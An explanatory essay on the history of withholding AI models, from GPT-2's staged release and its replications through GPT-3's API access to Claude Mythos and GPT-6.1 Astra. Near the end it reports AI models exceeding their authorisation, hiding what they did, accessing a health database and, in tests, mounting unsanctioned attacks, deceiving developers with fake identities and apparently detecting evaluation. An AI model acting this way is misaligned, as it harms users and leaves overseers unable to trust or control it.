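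OpenAI, however, built its detector from RoBERTa, an openly available language model not designed to generate text, and trained it on GPT-2's outputs. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa was better at detecting GPT-2's text than a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity. So a defender didn't necessarily need GPT-2's weights, and OpenAI had been releasing outputs since May. But the detector was more reliable when trained on text sampled from the model in several ways, and a fixed set of outputs can't cover every method an opponent might use. Anyone with the weights could produce new examples, including from fine-tuned versions. Withholding the weights probably slowed some work on detection, though less than the Grover result alone would suggest.

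### The replications

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of GPT-2's full size and then declined to publish it. He announced the model on 6 June 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he wrote that he would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter one.

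Leahy had no funding, but Google's research cloud programme gave him free use of its specialised processors, and he trained the model on them for about a week. He estimated that he spent 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on the project, mostly during April and May. In a long essay published the same day, he argued for release, partly because he thought it could help people learn to deal with misinformation, and asked readers to change his mind.

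OpenAI contacted Leahy almost at once, and he spent about an hour talking with Clark, Radford and Wu. He still wasn't convinced, but he came away believing that OpenAI had debated its decision internally far more than its blog post suggested. The conversation is some evidence that Radford and Wu were willing to defend the policy, although it doesn't show that either of them had proposed it.

A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, changed Leahy's mind. On 13 June Leahy announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model. He stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2, but he now thought that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be able to delay a release without ridicule or damage to their careers. He thought overriding OpenAI's decision would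 make that harder.

Leahy's model turned out to be poor. With OpenAI's help he tested it properly and gave the results in *Addendum* the same day. On the LAMBADA test, GPT-2's perplexity was 8.63 and his model's was 109.47. On two other standard datasets, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and 36.51, while his model scored 43.79 and 202.29. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest one, though he thought someone might save computing time by using it as a starting point for a better model. Keeping it private therefore protected hardly anyone directly, and the decision mattered mainly as a precedent.

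Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues did publish theirs. *OpenGPT-2* announced a 1.5-billion-parameter model in August, after OpenAI had released the 774-million one, and made the weights available to anyone. It put the value of the computing, which Google again provided free, at about $50,000, the figure Howard had estimated in February.

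Two students with no previous experience in language modelling replicated GPT-2 and gave two reasons for publishing their model. First, OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and if they could do it, so could many other people. Second, they considered large language models the best available means of detecting machine-written text. Their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They had tried several times to reach Radford and his co-authors to clarify details, without success.

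Leahy had hardware at least as powerful as OpenAI's and still failed, so computing power wasn't the only obstacle. He had to guess at parts of the training procedure that OpenAI hadn't published, and he used a different method for adjusting the parameters because the original needed too much memory. In the notes to his *GPT2* code, he wrote that he never found the cause of his model's poor performance. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted the published code for Grover and barely changed its settings. Two cases aren't conclusive, but they suggest that withholding the training code made replication harder, at least for individuals, until another laboratory published working code.

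OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most had kept their models private. Some laboratories took a similar approach with their own models. AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and Hugging Face, which builds language software, decided against publishing a large model.

The Grover team also published only its smaller models at first, sharing the largest, about the size of the full GPT-2, just with researchers who applied for it. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested that reviewers could examine a small model's code and vote on whether its makers should publish the larger ones. Zellers and colleagues later released everything, explaining in the notes to the code that several months had passed and others had published large models, so there was "little harm" in it. Grover's release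 followed much the same sequence as GPT-2's, with less publicity and a clearer explanation of why the restriction was no longer useful.

Solaiman and colleagues ended with three recommendations. They wanted AI researchers to develop frameworks for weighing the benefits of publication against its risks. They wanted infrastructure that would let many organisations share the work of risk analysis instead of leaving it to the model's developer. They also called for channels through which laboratories could discuss unreleased work, which had proved difficult. OpenAI complained that such conversations meant discussing proprietary systems and that it was often unclear whom to approach, and the Brown students had found OpenAI's own researchers hard to reach.

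### What remained to withhold, and why OpenAI released it

After 20 August, OpenAI was still withholding the largest model's weights, the training code and most of the dataset. By 29 August, when MIT Technology Review reported on the Brown replication, anyone could download a model of the same size with similar scores. Cohen told the magazine that OpenAI's policy was slowing countermeasures more than replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent.

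By then OpenAI had announced its plan to release the largest model. Under that plan, evidence could stop the release, but OpenAI didn't need new evidence to go ahead. It also never said how bad a finding would have to be to stop the release.

The findings OpenAI published in November were mixed. The small rise in credibility and the absence of visible misuse favoured release. But the Middlebury result was a partner's finding about misuse, the kind of evidence OpenAI had said might change the plan, and the detector fell well short of the accuracy OpenAI had asked for in August. OpenAI released the model anyway. It had also released the 774-million-parameter model in August despite its concerns, writing in the release post that research on how convincing synthetic text was had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

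So the evidence did little to change a plan that OpenAI had already made. A clear case of serious misuse would probably have delayed the final release, but eleven weeks without one was weak evidence of safety. OpenAI gave a different reason for completing the sequence. It acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but wrote that it was continuing in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". Clark had made a similar point to MIT Technology Review in August, saying that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. By November, OpenAI was justifying the procedure more by the wish to set a norm than by any estimate of the danger from GPT-2.

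Even then, OpenAI did not release the full training dataset, which has never been public, according to the model card for the 355-million-parameter version on Microsoft's *gpt2-medium* page. Gokaslan and Cohen had built a substitute, OpenWebText, from the same kind of Reddit links and published it alongside their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported a surge of interest in the dataset after chatbots became popular.

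## Where the people went and what later release decisions took from GPT-2

All eleven people who built GPT-2, signed its announcement or led OpenAI's later reports on it have left the company. At least four went to Anthropic, a rival lab that Dario Amodei founded in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees (Fortune, 2023).

| Person | After GPT-2 | Latest known role |
|---|---|---|
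| Alec Radford | Left OpenAI in December 2024 | Independent researcher (December 2024) |
| Jeffrey Wu | Left OpenAI by August 2024 | Not established |
| Rewon Child | Joined the start-up Inflection AI in 2022 | Not established |
| David Luan | Co-founded the start-up Adept in 2022, joined Amazon in 2024 | Head of Amazon's San Francisco AI lab (December 2024) |
| Dario Amodei | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | Chief executive of Anthropic (September 2026) |
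| Daniela Amodei | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | President of Anthropic (early 2026) |
| Ilya Sutskever | Left OpenAI in May 2024, co-founded Safe Superintelligence | Its chief executive (July 2025) |
| Jack Clark | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | At Anthropic (June 2026) |
| Miles Brundage | Left OpenAI in October 2024 | Head of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies (January 2026) |
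| Amanda Askell | Joined Anthropic in 2021 | Works on the character of Anthropic's Claude models (January 2026) |
| Irene Solaiman | At Hugging Face by 2023 | At Hugging Face (2025) |

The date beside each role is when the person was last known to hold it, so some of these people may have moved again by late 2026.

Two of the eleven have given reasons for leaving that concern OpenAI's conduct or what its staff could publish. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, Dario Amodei cited distrust and dishonesty, according to the summary in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Brundage wrote in 2024 that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. There is no evidence that GPT-2 led any of the eleven to leave, and the Amodeis stayed for about a year after OpenAI published the full model.

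### What would count as a precedent

People often call GPT-2 a precedent for later decisions to withhold AI models, but they can mean any of three things, which don't always occur together. The laboratory may have cited GPT-2 when explaining its decision. It may have used the same method, such as publishing small versions first or sharing the model with chosen partners. Or some of the same people may have made the decision, bringing their experience of 2019 with them.

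### Publication norms and GPT-3

In early March 2019, within weeks of OpenAI's GPT-2 decision, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, held a dinner with OpenAI to discuss whether researchers should review risky work before publishing it. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley write in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the GPT-2 decision inspired the event. The guests played a review panel at an imaginary company and decided whether to publish a hypothetical advance. One example was a system for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, which is close to the problem Anthropic faced seven years later.

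The guests tended to see review as a way of delaying publication, because another laboratory might publish similar work within months or years. Many also thought it was easier to prevent misuse when designing a project than after finishing it. In an informal survey of 20 researchers afterwards, some wanted openness in almost all cases, some thought review before publication might be useful, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if AI researchers were going to restrict publication, they should follow common standards rather than let each organisation invent its own.

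The Partnership published six recommendations on responsible publication in 2021. GPT-2 had started the discussion OpenAI wanted, but Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, still found no overarching standard for releasing AI systems and no body that could set one. The need for these was the one thing the dinner guests had agreed on.

By then OpenAI had changed how it released models. According to Hao, Amodei had argued for building GPT-2's successor quickly but not releasing it immediately. OpenAI announced that successor, GPT-3, in 2020 and offered it through an API, which lets customers' programs send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive its output. OpenAI said that the income would help pay for research, that few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and that it could respond to misuse more easily than if it had published the weights.

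The third reason addresses a weakness of the 2019 plan, which was that OpenAI could not take back a version of GPT-2 once it had published it. Solaiman explains that a company offering a model through an API can track what users do, limit how much they use it, and withdraw access. But outsiders learn much less about the model. GPT-3's first users could only send it queries, and researchers had to use a testing tool to work out how many parameters the models behind the service had.

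GPT-3 is a strong candidate for the third meaning of precedent, since seven of the eleven people in the table co-wrote its paper. Its release method was less like GPT-2's, because OpenAI controlled the risk by choosing who could use the model and had no plan to publish the weights later. The first of OpenAI's three reasons, income from selling access, was also new. OpenAI did not sell access to GPT-2 in 2019, so it had no such income to protect by withholding the weights.

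### Solaiman's degrees of access

By 2023 Solaiman was at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. In her paper, she describes release as a range of options, running from fully closed through staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights to fully open. People use a hosted model through a simple interface, such as a chat page. A downloadable model isn't fully open if its developer withholds something else, such as the training data. Solaiman classes GPT-2's original release as staged, but notes that today it might count as downloadable.

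Staged release fits awkwardly in such a list because it is a schedule, while the other options describe what outsiders can do at a given moment. A developer can stage a release by model size, as OpenAI did, or by kind of access. In 2022 the start-up Stability AI tried staging by access with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. It offered a hosted version first and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. OpenAI had taken a similar risk when it gave outside partners access to the full GPT-2, relying mainly on a legal agreement for protection. Solaiman warns that limiting downloads to selected people is technically unreliable because researchers share within their circles, though she still thinks it creates a useful barrier.

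Solaiman also found that developers had more often closed or limited access to their language models since GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed relatively open, while large companies tended to keep their more powerful ones closed. The timing alone can't show that GPT-2 influenced this trend. Solaiman suggests that powerful models may need more safeguards, and points out that many more large companies had become able to build them. Those companies had commercial reasons for secrecy regardless of GPT-2.

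In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman and six co-authors went further, arguing that who can use a model depends not just on whether its developer publishes it, but also on people's computing power, the technical skill it demands and how useful it is for their purposes. Clark concluded something similar about GPT-2, that misuse became common only when the tools were simple. On this view, OpenAI's first release was more limited than it looked, since most people couldn't have run even the smallest model.

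### Claude Mythos

Dario Amodei also withheld a model at Anthropic. NDTV quotes him as saying that in 2022, before ChatGPT, the company had an early version of its first Claude model and chose not to release it. He feared that a release "would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. OpenAI was similarly cautious with GPT-2 in 2019, but it warned about people misusing the model, while Amodei was worried about how other companies would react.

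The closest parallel with GPT-2 came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to make it generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing, gives the model's ability to attack software as the main reason. Without human help, Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, a skill that helps defenders repair software but also helps attackers break into it.

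Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Under the terms, they could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and priced the model at $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to it and $125 per million it produced.

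OpenAI had also shared GPT-2 with chosen partners, but mostly so they could study the danger. The Glasswing partners could reduce the danger from Claude Mythos, because many of them owned the software that needed repair. This makes the comparison with computer security much stronger than it was in 2019. EFF's objection that no vendor could make the repair doesn't apply to Glasswing, because Apple and Microsoft can repair their operating systems. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) defended the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare.

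OpenAI announced its concerns about GPT-2 first and gathered most of its evidence over the following nine months, whereas Anthropic tested Mythos before announcing its decision. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model, and Anthropic published the results with its decision.

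Even with better evidence, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos was a discretionary choice, as OpenAI's had been with GPT-2. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, a designated officer makes the final determination on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment. But Anthropic states that those rules did not require it to withhold Mythos, and it judged that catastrophic risks remained low. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wrote only that "we decided" in its account of the release process, without naming the person responsible. Amodei was chief executive and presumably agreed, but his position alone doesn't show who proposed the restriction or made the final decision.

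That account doesn't mention GPT-2, but other people made the comparison. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from the public altogether. This overstates how rare the practice was, since Solaiman lists Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher among systems that their makers announced but kept closed. Nor was GPT-2 withheld altogether, because OpenAI published a small version on the first day. Mowshowitz also argued, more convincingly, that OpenAI had acted on a general precaution because it didn't know what GPT-2 would do, whereas Anthropic could point to particular attacks that Mythos made possible.

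The restriction lasted about two months in its original form. According to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with additional safety limits, and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to selected users. Anthropic therefore staged the release by the strength of the safeguards and the choice of users, not by model size.

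Within days the US government overrode the company. An Anthropic source told Axios that the administration gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat" (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The White House then placed the models under export controls, and users lost access to Fable that night. Later that month, Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. No government had played a visible part in the GPT-2 decision in 2019, but by the time the Fable models returned to public release later in 2026, a laboratory could no longer assume that it alone would decide when to release a model.

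### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Associated Press reported a delay (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), while Reuters reported that OpenAI had abandoned the launch. Both were partly right, since OpenAI gave up on that version but planned to build later ones from the same base model, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

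The evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, quotes Jain as saying the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deception than the previous model, including cases where it did not accurately disclose its actions.

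This danger differs from the one OpenAI described in 2019, which was that a dishonest person might use GPT-2 to write fake news. GPT-6.1 Astra might exceed its instructions while working for an honest customer. Much of the 2019 argument was about who could replicate the model and whether anyone could detect its text, so it has little bearing on this case. OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2's weights from people who wanted to run the model themselves, whereas this time it kept customers from using a model on its own service.

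A model that acts on its own can also do harm before its release. OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks in the summer after an incident involving the company Hugging Face. It held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter security requirements, and restarted one on 28 August. Reuters reported that an OpenAI model had accessed Australia's health system database. Withholding GPT-2 from the public removed most of the danger OpenAI had described, at least from its own copy of the model, whereas withholding a model like Astra protects customers but does not remove the risk from training and internal use.

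Jain gave the reasons for the decision, and Beaumont attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, but neither establishes who had the final say. Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right call but that no private company should make it, since competitors have strong incentives to ignore similar warnings. EFF had made a milder version of this complaint about GPT-2, asking OpenAI to consult a wider group of experts.

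Jackson also expected people to call the announcement a publicity stunt, as critics had called the GPT-2 decision in 2019. That charge is harder to sustain here because OpenAI gave up a product launch the day before its developer conference, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it lost some goodwill among researchers but no comparable sales.

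But testing before release has limits. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, Britain's AI Security Institute published findings on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor that OpenAI had already released. Jackson reports that in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive developers. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret.

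### What laboratories and the public learned

On a favourable reading, GPT-2 taught laboratories to test their models before releasing them. OpenAI published a list of possible misuses in February 2019 with few experiments to support it, while Anthropic had working attacks and outside testers before it announced Mythos. Clark has said that OpenAI ran too few experiments on GPT-2, and he later co-founded Anthropic, so he could plausibly have brought the lesson with him.

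But the difference may be due more to the kind of danger than to anything people learned. Anthropic could check whether Mythos had broken into a browser, while OpenAI had no equally direct test of whether GPT-2 would damage public debate. Its later surveys of how credible people found the text didn't provide one. Laboratories also had much stronger reasons to test by 2026, since their models could act on other people's computers and a failure could make them lose customers or prompt government intervention. They might well have built the same testing programmes even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 all at once.

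Critics draw the opposite lesson, that people learned from GPT-2 to discount such warnings. InfoQ (2026) reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos, Reddit commenters asked whether the danger was hype and brought up GPT-2. After Fable 5 came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Anthropic in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* of playing the media "like a fiddle", and noted that both Amodeis and Clark had signed the GPT-2 announcement. In his view, Anthropic had called a model too dangerous to release, then added some guardrails and sold it.

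Marcus is right about the people, but the overlap doesn't show that either warning was insincere. If Anthropic meant what it said, one would also expect a two-month delay followed by a release with more safeguards. And the Mythos warning was easier to check, because dozens of outside organisations had the model and could see whether the flaws it found in their software were real. Still, the comments suggest that OpenAI's announcement made some people more sceptical of later warnings. They remembered that GPT-2 had turned out to do little visible harm, and so doubted the warning about a much more capable model.

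A related worry is that GPT-2 gave companies a respectable reason for secrecy, as EFF had predicted in 2019. GPT-3 is the best evidence for this, because OpenAI cited both misuse and income when it kept the weights private. Both reasons favoured the same policy, so it is hard to tell how much each counted. But GPT-2 is a poor precedent for permanent secrecy, because OpenAI published all four models within nine months, even though its evidence on misuse and detection was mixed. Companies that never publish their weights have kept the public warning and selected partners from OpenAI's 2019 policy but dropped the eventual public release.
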